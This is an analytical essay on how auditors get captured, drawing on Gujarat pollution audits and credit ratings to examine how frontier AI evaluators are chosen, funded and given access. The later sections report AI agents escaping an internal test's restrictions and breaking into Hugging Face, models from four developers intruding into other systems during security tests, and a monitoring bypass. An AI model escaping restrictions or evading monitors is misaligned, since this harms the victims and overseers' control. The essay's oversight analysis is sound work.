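Credit ratings offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

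The gap between the agencies grew with the amount of business, which suggests leniency, since a difference in methods alone wouldn't obviously have that effect. But the comparison covers only two agencies and doesn't by itself show whose ratings predicted default better. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied a single agency's ratings of complex securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between their ratings predicted later downgrades.

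When investors pay, rating agencies compete for an audience rather than for clients, and they face the same problem as newspapers whose scoops are copied. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $2,000 to each of 100 investors, or $200,000 in total. Each investor would rather wait for someone else to buy the rating and pass it on. If only 40 pay, the agency can't cover its costs. Keeping ratings secret would help the agency but deprive the public of a useful warning.

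Investors can also want to hide bad news. A bank that holds a company's bonds may want the rating to stay high until it has sold them. If that bank is the agency's largest subscriber, it has the same kind of influence as a company that pays for its own rating.

### Does compulsory rotation help?

Some regulators limit how long an auditor can keep a client, which reduces how much the auditor can lose by displeasing that client. An auditor that expects ten more years of work at a profit of $10,000 a year risks losing $100,000, ignoring interest, if it gives an unfavourable report. If it has to leave after two more years, it risks only $20,000.

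Gujarat already required rotation before the experiment. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, but false reports were still common. The plant also chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helped firms win work. Rotation can't do much to stop clients from shopping for lenient auditors if they choose each replacement themselves.

In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, a second inspector who knows that the first one took a bribe collects a large reward for exposing it. A new auditor might likewise expose its predecessor's lies, but it has a good reason to keep quiet if it depends on the client for its fee.

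The United States has not required companies to rotate their audit firms. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation when Congress was preparing the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, but the law did not include it. The individual partners in charge of an audit do have to rotate.

Experiments give little support for compulsory rotation. A laboratory study by Piercey and colleagues, described by the Isenberg School of Management, found that it made auditors less sceptical of managers. Piercey notes that auditors who have been in the job longer tend to do better audits, but that this alone doesn't show whether experience improves audits or good auditors keep their clients.

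Other studies look at whether rotation makes auditors seem more independent. In *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence*, non-professional investors saw no clear difference between replacing the whole firm every five years and replacing only the partner. They had more confidence in the auditor when the company had a strong audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) argues that rotation may not work if managers heavily influence who comes next. Investors' impressions don't show whether auditors report more honestly, but the argument about appointments fits what happened in Gujarat.

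### Problems with putting an outsider in charge

The outsider who assigns the work may take bribes too. Suppose two of ten auditors would sell a false report, which is worth $50,000 to a plant after it has paid the auditor. A plant that chooses its own auditor can hire one of these two. Under random assignment, it has a 20 per cent chance of getting one. An official who can rig the draw raises the chance to 100 per cent, so the plant would pay up to $40,000 for this favour. If the same official assigns auditors to hundreds of plants, he or she can undo the reform for all of them.

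The Gujarat experiment couldn't test this danger, because the researchers assigned the auditors themselves. They recommend that the regulator take over and keep assigning auditors at random. A public draw would leave officials less room for favours than a private decision about which auditor is most suitable. The regulator would also have to keep the dates of back-checks secret, since a plant could prepare for a visit if someone leaked the date.

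Random assignment may also weaken the reward for doing good work. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 auditors that plants in Gujarat had chosen. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, but a few were accurate. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 2,800 rupees (12 per cent) more per audit than one at the 25th. Plants with more accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues suggest that cleaner plants hired good auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

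A lottery takes this option away from clean plants and gives a careful auditor no more work than a careless one. In the experiment, the number of plants an auditor received depended on how many certified teams it had. But the market's reward for accuracy was small, and with so few auditors the difference in pay could easily have been due to chance. The bonuses in the second year were much larger. An auditor in the most accurate half received 17,500 rupees more per audit than one in the least accurate quarter.

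Such bonuses reward only what a back-check can measure, so they work well for reports of a chemical's concentration in waste water but not for advice on how to reduce it. The bonuses also depended on how each auditor compared with the others, so half of the auditors would have received the top rate even if all had agreed to underreport pollution.

Finally, someone has to set the fees and find the money. The fees have to be high enough that auditors aren't tempted to skip measurements again, but not so high that they waste money. Duflo and colleagues raised the money for the pool themselves. At 45,000 rupees each, annual audits for all 473 plants would cost about 21 million rupees ($430,000). If the plants had to contribute, they would have a reason to press for lower fees, and industry in Gujarat had already tried and failed in court to end the audits altogether.

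The researchers based their fee on the regulator's published charges for taking and testing samples, plus a small margin. A formula like this is harder to manipulate than a fee that officials negotiate each year. It works less well when evaluators disagree about which tests are necessary, because the cost of a proper evaluation is then also in dispute.

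## Who chooses and pays independent AI evaluators today?

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, usually choose their own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The factories always paid their auditors, but METR, one of the best-known AI evaluators, takes no money from the companies whose systems it tests.

AI evaluators test what a system can do, such as breaking into computer networks, and whether it behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Some also examine a company's safety procedures. Developers do most of this testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards (public reports on their new models) and finds that 68 per cent were internal. Outsiders therefore did at most 166, or about two per card.

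### Developers decide when to invite an evaluator

OpenAI's safety framework provides for outside evaluation if the company decides that a model needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the framework at 25 per cent for having outsiders repeat its tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says its members decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them.

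Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect a good result. Suppose ten models are about to be released, five of them with a serious problem. If developers invite an evaluator to test four of the sound models and one of the flawed ones, four of its five reports will be favourable, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes.

Evaluators don't always need a developer's invitation to test a model. METR lists 22 assessments since 2023 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three had no company involvement and cover DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most advanced models on computers they control, so outsiders need the developer's permission to test those models before release.

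### Who pays the evaluators

The main evaluators get their money from different places, but all of them depend on developers for access:

| Evaluator | Type of organisation | Main source of money | What developers provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Donations | Access and free computing |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Fees, with some philanthropic support | Access and fees |
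| Irregular | Company with venture investors | Investors and clients | Access and fees |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Taxpayers | Access |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government body | Taxpayers | Access |

METR's donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. It can't accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. However, METR acknowledges that the companies give it a significant number of free tokens. A token is a fragment of text, and developers normally charge for each one that a model reads or writes.

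The free tokens that AI developers give evaluators can be worth a lot of money. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI's researchers each use around $600 worth of tokens a day. If 30 evaluators each used as many, their tokens would be worth $4.5 million over 250 working days. METR also uses its free tokens for research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew them could disrupt that work as well as the evaluation of its own models. METR therefore has something to lose, although there is no evidence that it has softened a finding to keep its tokens.

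METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove, but outsiders can't expect to see all of its dealings with developers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its funding and relationships with AI companies as well as technical information.

Refusing fees also makes it harder to hire. METR's head, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, writes that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff. Donors must therefore cover salaries that a commercial evaluator could pay out of its fees.

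Apollo Research specialises in detecting whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits Apollo to refusing payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a developer from working on that developer's evaluation, and commits Apollo to turning down work that would misrepresent its research.

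The first rule avoids the problem with credit rating agencies, which were typically paid only if the borrower accepted the rating. But a developer that dislikes Apollo's report can still hire someone else next time. Apollo has also had other income, which makes losing a client less damaging. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700.

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but also has a stated public purpose. It cited growing demand for its research and evaluations, and said it was creating a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human help. If a developer bought this software while Apollo was evaluating its models, Apollo would have a conflict of interest similar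 to that of an accounting firm that sells consulting to a company it audits. The four rules cover grants and investments but not product sales. Apollo has also introduced governance mechanisms to protect its mission, and these may limit the conflict.

Irregular tests AI models for security risks and is the most conventional business of the three. Irregular (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and that its annual revenue had reached "millions". ITPro reports that the investment valued the company at $450 million. Even if its annual revenue was $9 million, the valuation was 50 times that, so the investors were paying mostly for contracts that Irregular had yet to win. The need to win those contracts gives Irregular a strong reason to protect its reputation, but also to keep the leading AI developers as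 clients.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that developers fund some of the outside organisations that help evaluate them. The rest of the money comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The fund would resemble the central pool in Gujarat, except that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would start it.

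### Government evaluators need access too

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's money, but it may need the developer's cooperation. According to ITPro, Anthropic reportedly withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a developer that can exclude a public evaluator has some of the same power over it as over a private one.

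American testing also began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to new models before and after release. In February 2025 the institute chose Scale AI, a private company, as the first outside evaluator that could test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers who used Scale AI's service could decide whether to share their results with the government. A developer could therefore keep a bad result to itself, as a bond issuer can in Bolton and colleagues' model. Scale AI mainly sold training data for AI, so it had customers in the industry it was evaluating.

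Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman raise a different concern about the American centre, which is part of the Department of Commerce. The executive branch controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers. A developer might make its models favour the president's policies to please the administration, and an evaluator that answers to the same administration would have little reason to expose this. This would be capture for political advantage instead of money. Dillingham and colleagues give no example of it happening, but they want Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch.

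### How much do evaluators compete?

Developers have few outside evaluators to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio as examples of private evaluators, and notes that they often focus on particular risks. SecureBio, for example, works on biological risks. A developer that wants a test for scheming may therefore find only one or two organisations with much experience of it.

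The evaluators have few potential clients too. Irregular has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. An evaluator with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, whereas a New York garage would lose very little if one driver went elsewhere.

A developer that is unhappy with its evaluator can also use its own staff instead of finding a more lenient evaluator, unless a law or a promise requires an outside evaluation. Developers already do this for most tests. An evaluator that wants to win or keep a contract may therefore worry less about its rivals than about the developer hiring no evaluator.

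The choice of evaluators is starting to widen. ITPro reports that Anthropic has made a deal with Accenture, a large consulting company, to place AI specialists inside Anthropic and monitor its development practices. Accenture has many sources of income, so losing this contract would hurt it less than it would hurt a small evaluator. But Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, which may give it a commercial interest in good relations with developers.

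People also disagree about which evaluators to trust. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, many of whose members worry about dangers from AI. The Frontier Model Forum's account of how developers use outside assessors described accreditation standards as still at an early stage. Without such standards, a developer can reject an inconvenient evaluator as biased or unqualified, and the public can't easily tell whether that is the real reason.

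### Control over what evaluators publish

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, since an evaluator may see training methods that would be valuable to competitors. But a developer that can veto publication can also suppress an embarrassing finding without paying a bribe.

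Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrower arrangement, in which the developer would see the report first and could remove sensitive information but not criticism. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if any of the removed information mattered to its conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, also wants evaluators to have full editorial control, avoid payments that depend on results, and avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess.

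Developers have sometimes allowed unfavourable findings to come out. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass monitoring entirely. METR shared its findings with Anthropic and then published a report. This shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer that invited it in, although Anthropic may have been more willing than most companies to hear about problems.

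Evaluators also learn from a developer's employees, who may contradict what their managers have said. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will find it harder to check what the company tells them.

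### One supplier and four developers

In 2026, AI models from four developers broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testing firm Irregular was involved in all four cases, which the developers disclosed separately. Meta confirmed its case in early August and blamed a mistake by Irregular, "an independent testing company Meta uses" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also named Irregular, and a spokesperson for the firm told the BBC that Meta's case involved the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

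Google disclosed its case last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had told all four companies in late July. Irregular therefore knew that its clients shared a problem well before the public did. Nothing suggests that anyone paid Irregular to keep quiet. It already had reason to do so because the mistake was partly or wholly its own, and its contracts may also have required confidentiality.

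The episode shows how four evaluations can provide less protection than four independent ones would. When four developers share a tester, one mistake by that tester can affect all four instead of just one. A shared tester can also notice a pattern that no single developer can see, but the public benefits only if the tester is free to report it and willing to admit its own part in it.

Disclosure by one developer may encourage others to look for similar problems. Freedman and Hadfield write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that Anthropic found its incidents when it reviewed its records after an announcement by OpenAI. They also stress that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or required the companies to disclose them.

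### Parallel reports on one attack

OpenAI's announcement was about an attack in July, when its agents escaped the restrictions of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, all published reports on the attack.

Readers could compare OpenAI's account with one from outsiders, but both accounts depended on OpenAI. METR and Redwood worked together in OpenAI's offices. Charnock and colleagues report that they couldn't question the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant computer systems. They also had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, because there was too much material for a small team to read.

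OpenAI planned for the visit to last two days. After seeing earlier versions of the report, it agreed to two more visits, and the investigation took six days in all. The extra visits let the evaluators clear up questions, which is a point in OpenAI's favour. But OpenAI could have refused them, which shows that it controlled the investigation.

Two reports aren't fully independent checks if both rely on evidence from the same company. Suppose a developer has ten relevant records and shows the same six to two evaluators. The second may notice something the first missed, but neither can find what is in the other four.

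Hugging Face was in a different position because the attack took place on its own systems, so it didn't need OpenAI's permission to examine the records. Freedman and Hadfield write that Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and that OpenAI said it had noticed too. OpenAI would have found it much harder to hide the attack than a problem that left evidence only on OpenAI's computers.

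### Pledges to let evaluators in

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would permanently host outside evaluators and give them desks in its offices, company laptops and access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues call such arrangements embedded assessments.

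These promises leave the choice of evaluator with the developer. CNBC reports that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators, what access they will have or whom they will report to. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors and will announce the details later. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI will pay the assessors, whether it can dismiss them after a critical report or whether anyone will check their work.

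Some other industries also have permanent inspectors on site, but the government chooses them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two at each nuclear plant. A plant can't replace them with more agreeable inspectors, although inspectors who work in one place for years may become friendly with its staff. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating AI evaluators or having colleagues who aren't stationed at the developer review their findings. Rotation will be difficult while so few people are qualified.

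In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. It also argued that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators. The argument is plausible, but evaluators like Apollo have their own interest in it, because embedded assessments would create more work for them.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary, so the companies can choose whom to work with, and no uniform rules govern what the evaluators do.

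### Laws that would require an audit

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which from 2028 requires large developers of advanced AI to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether they comply with the law's safety requirements. Because the developer must retain the auditor, it will presumably choose and pay one itself, unless regulators restrict its choice.

Among other things, the law requires developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a developer has published one. Judging whether the framework keeps a new model safe is much harder, and a compliance audit may not cover that question.

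The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring testing. Companies that sign it must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" evaluate their models. Here too, the company has to find the evaluators.

In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would create licensed Independent Verification Organizations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits, according to Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill. Licensing would add a check on evaluators, who could lose their licences as well as their clients. Freedman and Hadfield also praise the bill for creating a market for verification. But if developers can choose any licensed organisation and pay it themselves, they will be in much the same position as New York drivers choosing a garage.

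Two California bills introduced in 2025 also dealt with private evaluators. SB 813 proposed that the state approve organisations to certify AI developers or their products. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help people avoid an auditor with a record of false reports only if someone had repeated enough of the auditor's tests to find out that the reports were false.

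## Would competition make AI evaluators easier or harder to capture?

Today, a developer that dislikes its outside evaluators can often do without them. If a law required every powerful new model to have a certificate from an approved evaluator, demand for certificates would draw new evaluators into the market. The most lenient might then win the most clients, which is the same pressure New York's garages face.

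As with the garages, none of this requires a bribe. Even *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that argues against further investment in evaluators, doesn't allege that a developer has paid one to hide a finding. But if competition makes evaluators lenient without being paid, it also makes them cheap to bribe.

### When developers want their faults found

Lenient evaluators win clients only if developers want leniency. A company that expects a fault to cost it money after release would rather find it first, as a bank may pay security experts to try to break into its systems. Evaluators would then compete to find the most faults, and a lenient one would get no work.

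Suppose a fault would cost a developer $40 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it became public after release. Fixing it first would delay the release and cost $10 million. The developer gains by fixing the fault if the chance of it becoming public is above 25 per cent.

Now suppose the fault has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, most of it to other people. If the developer would bear $500 million of this, its expected loss is only $5 million, so it would rather not delay, even though the expected loss to everyone is $1 billion. Competition to find faults therefore works best for faults that appear often and hurt the developer. Evaluators that compete on the number of faults they find may also concentrate on the easy ones and miss a rare but dangerous one.

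As a kind of back-check, a regulator could send evaluators a mixture of real models and models with planted faults, without telling them which is which. But training a flawed copy of every model could double the cost of training, unless someone can add the faults cheaply afterwards, and a dangerous copy might get out. Evaluators might also guess which model was real, because people in a small industry soon hear when a developer finishes training one.

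Another idea is to make evaluators pay the developer if a fault they didn't report causes harm. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million from a contract but would owe $10 million for such a fault. If a hidden fault has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm, hiding it costs the evaluator $2 million on average, more than the contract is worth. The payment must be smaller than the developer's own loss, or the developer would profit from the failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, and organisations of that size could not pay enough to cover a catastrophe.

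### Letting licensed regulators compete

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to hire one. Developers could choose their regulator and switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), contained the same plan. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be subject to this kind of regulation, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

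Hadfield and Clark address the worry about leniency by having the government set the results that each regulator must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, so that regulators would not compete on quality. The government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short, so a lenient regulator would soon lose its licence and therefore its clients.

This works if the government can measure the results. Self-driving cars have enough accidents for officials to compare one regulator's clients with another's, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a good regulator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a bad regulator's clients have a 1 in 100 chance. There is about a 90 per cent chance that the bad regulator's clients will cause no disasters in ten years.

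Hadfield and Clark suggest that a group of experts judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model won't help someone make biological weapons. This is probably the best available substitute for an accident rate, but the experts would judge methods rather than results. If they can't tell a thorough test from a shallow one, regulators that compete on cost will have a reason to offer the shallow one.

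Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They hope rivals would expose regulators that do this, since a regulator loses business when another wins clients by being lax. But a rival needs evidence to expose them, and a regulator that has never tested a model may have none.

They also warn that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market. They claim that one advantage of their plan is that a government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so the government would have about as many regulators to watch as developers.

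Two earlier failures show why they put so much weight on government oversight. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Boeing was largely certifying its own aircraft, and the US aviation regulator relied on that work but had too little money to supervise it properly. Competition between watchdogs therefore can't explain the second failure.

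### Paying regulators to catch developers

A government could also try to reward good regulators directly. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market in which each regulator decides whether to pay for good tests. Developers see this choice before they decide how safe to be. Regulators and developers then copy their most successful peers.

The obvious reward is a bounty for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches, but this doesn't reward careful regulators if developers behave safely whenever they face one. Suppose good tests cost $1 million and the bounty is $1.2 million. A careful regulator spends $1 million and catches nobody, so it does worse than a careless regulator, which also catches nobody but spends nothing. Raising the bounty to $100 million would make no difference, because the careful regulator would still never collect it.

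Bova and colleagues find that it works better to pay every regulator and take the money back from any that misses unsafe behaviour. The careful regulator now keeps its $1.2 million and makes a $200,000 profit. The careless one attracts unsafe developers, fails to catch them and has to return the payment. In their simulations, many regulators then choose good tests, though some still don't.

The bounty in Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme works because the inspectors already have proof of the fault and need a reason to reveal it. In Bova and colleagues' model, regulators have to spend resources to look for the fault. AI evaluators need incentives both to look for faults and to reveal them, so a reward for exposing a lie may do little to improve their tests.

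Bova and colleagues don't include bribes, but a payment that the government can take back would also give a regulator something to lose by accepting a bribe. If the government discovers one hidden fault in five, a regulator that hides a fault loses an average of $240,000 of its $1.2 million payment, so a bribe slightly above $240,000 would be enough to persuade it. The government therefore needs its own way of finding faults that regulators don't report. A larger payment would help too, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can lead to too much regulation where the risks are low.

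### What several evaluators can offer

A single public evaluator would not have to compete for clients, but it might not have enough staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialist non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of the most advanced AI. It argues that a large and varied pool of auditors would bring more expertise and encourage new methods. Apollo, for example, looks mainly for deception, while Transluce, another non-profit, examines what happens inside a model.

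Using different methods helps only if evaluators share enough of what they learn. An evaluator that competes for clients may keep its best test secret, so its rivals continue to miss the fault that test would find. Publishing every test isn't a good solution either, because a developer could train its models to pass.

The other main argument for having several evaluators is that neither a developer nor a government can silence them all by capturing one. A president who wanted to hide a dangerous fault in a model used by the army might pressure a public evaluator, but would find it harder to silence private evaluators in three other countries. In Hadfield and Clark's plan, private regulators would ideally hold licences from several governments, so a regulator that lost one licence for refusing to cooperate could still work elsewhere.

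*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes an oversight body to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. This would again create a single body that someone might capture, and whoever did could discipline every auditor. The paper therefore suggests that several governments share the power to appoint and remove board members, that funding come from many sources, and that many board members come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo, so they may benefit if auditing grows.

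### What would make competition protective?

Whether additional evaluators make capture harder depends on five features of the market:

| Question | More evaluators make capture harder if | They help little, or do harm, if |
|---|---|---|
| Can an evaluator publish without the developer's consent? | Each can reveal a fault by itself | The developer can block every report |
| What can one finding do? | One adverse finding stops a release | One favourable finding permits it |
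| Do several evaluators examine the same model? | Each has a chance to find the fault | Each sees a different model or a different risk |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Someone other than the developer | The developer, who can replace a strict one |
| How much of an evaluator's income comes from one client? | A small share | A large share |

If a developer can veto publication, the public will learn no more when ten evaluators find a fault than when one does. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (Arnav, 2026) proposes that outside auditors test each model at least a week before its release and commit to publishing the results at launch. People would then expect a report, so its absence would be a warning. A briber would have to buy a false report, which is riskier for the auditor than silence because others might later prove it wrong.

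*Frontier AI Auditing* allows more secrecy. The developer's board would receive the full report, while the public might see only the developer's summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over what to leave out. Publishing only a summary protects trade secrets, but it gives the developer more chances to pressure the auditor, who has to approve the summary as well as the report.

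An adverse finding currently gives an evaluator little direct power over a model's release. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* says its author knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a developer to block, postpone or limit a model. An evaluator therefore relies mainly on the developer's goodwill or on public embarrassment. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, each developer would normally need approval from only one regulator in each country, so a law could give evaluators more power and still let developers choose the most lenient one.

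Letting any evaluator stop a release would prevent such shopping. But honest mistakes would hold up more safe models, just as the strict rule for brakes blocked sound ones. A dishonest evaluator could also demand money from an honest developer. If a delay would cost $10 million, the developer might pay $1 million to have a false objection withdrawn.

Requiring verifiable evidence would reduce both dangers. If a model breaks into a computer network during a test, the evaluator can keep a record and others can try to repeat the test. An opinion that a company's safety procedures are inadequate is much harder to check. It would make sense to let a single verifiable finding stop a release, but to have an opinion lead only to a second review.

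### Specialists, second opinions and the choice of evaluator

Arnav would ideally have separate organisations for subjects such as coding, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Specialists are likely to run better tests. But if only one of them examines biological risks, a developer with a fault in that area needs to capture only one evaluator, however many others it employs. The same is true if several specialists work under a lead auditor, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests, and only the lead auditor may report.

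The simplest remedy is to have a second evaluator repeat some of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this as a way for the oversight body to inspect auditors, and also recommends measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Not every test would need repeating. In Gujarat, back-checks covered only a fifth of the readings, though plants also lost the power to choose their auditors. A second evaluator would need the same access as the first, and the developer might resist revealing its secrets to more people.

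Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch regulators easily, so that regulators keep improving their methods to win clients. But easy switching lets developers leave strict regulators as well as slow ones. A government could limit this by allowing changes only on fixed dates and making the old regulator publish a final report. Developers could still choose their regulator, but they couldn't switch to escape a finding they had just received.

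*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes a second kind of competition, between the market of private regulators and the existing legal system. If developers could stay outside the market, private regulators could lose clients even if they were all equally strict, because a developer could go without one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors competing for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up "rubber stamping" their work. It recommends standard contracts, to make it harder for companies to shop for lenient auditors, and progress by the end of 2026 towards auditors being funded in ways that don't make them depend on those companies. The options it gives include an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator and payment by insurers, but it doesn't choose between them.

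Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money when an auditor misses a fault that leads to a claim. They would prefer a strict auditor, unless strictness drove away too many customers. But they have no such reason to care about losses they don't cover, which may include the worst catastrophes. Arnav prefers non-profit auditors that take money from developers, governments and donors, with no funder large enough to control them and no developer on their boards. Developers would still choose which tests the auditor runs, so they could leave out one they expected to fail.

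### An evaluator with five clients

In other industries, an auditor often counts as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and 11 to keep each below 10 per cent. *Frontier AI Auditing* says AI auditors probably can't meet these limits, because so few companies build the most advanced models. It suggests raising the limit or having auditors take on other work.

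The following example is hypothetical. An evaluator has five equal clients, each of which will bring it $4 million in profit over the coming years. It finds a serious fault in one client's model and must decide whether to report it. It expects the following:

| | No rival | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the client leaves after an adverse report | 10% | 75% |
| Share of its business the evaluator loses if it hides the fault and the fault later appears | Half | All |

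An evaluator with no rivals loses an average of only $400,000 by reporting honestly, because the client can't get a certificate elsewhere. But it would also keep half of its $20 million business after a scandal, because its other clients couldn't go elsewhere either. With three rivals, an honest report costs the evaluator an average of $3 million, and a scandal costs it the whole $20 million.

The price of silence is the expected cost of a scandal minus the expected cost of an honest report. If it's negative, the evaluator does better by hiding the fault even if nobody pays it. The last column assumes that the four evaluators divide the same five clients, so each has an average of 1.25 clients, worth $5 million:

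| Chance that the hidden fault later appears | No rival | Three rivals, and the evaluator still has five clients | Three rivals, and all four evaluators share the five clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 million | −$1 million | −$2.5 million |
| 30% | $2.6 million | $3 million | −$1.5 million |
| 50% | $4.6 million | $7 million | −$0.5 million |

If the market grows enough for the evaluator to keep five clients, rivals make it easier to capture when hidden faults rarely come to light, but harder when they often do. The two effects balance when a hidden fault has a 26 per cent chance of coming to light. If the rivals split the existing clients, the evaluator hides the fault without a bribe at every probability in the table. This agrees with Strausz's result that a certifier with less future business is harder to keep honest.

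The result depends heavily on the 75 per cent. If a regulator assigned the evaluators, they wouldn't lose work over an adverse report. An evaluator would then need a bribe of $1.5 million to stay silent about a fault with a 30 per cent chance of appearing, even with the clients divided between four evaluators. To silence an evaluator it can't dismiss, a developer would have to offer a bribe, which someone might discover.

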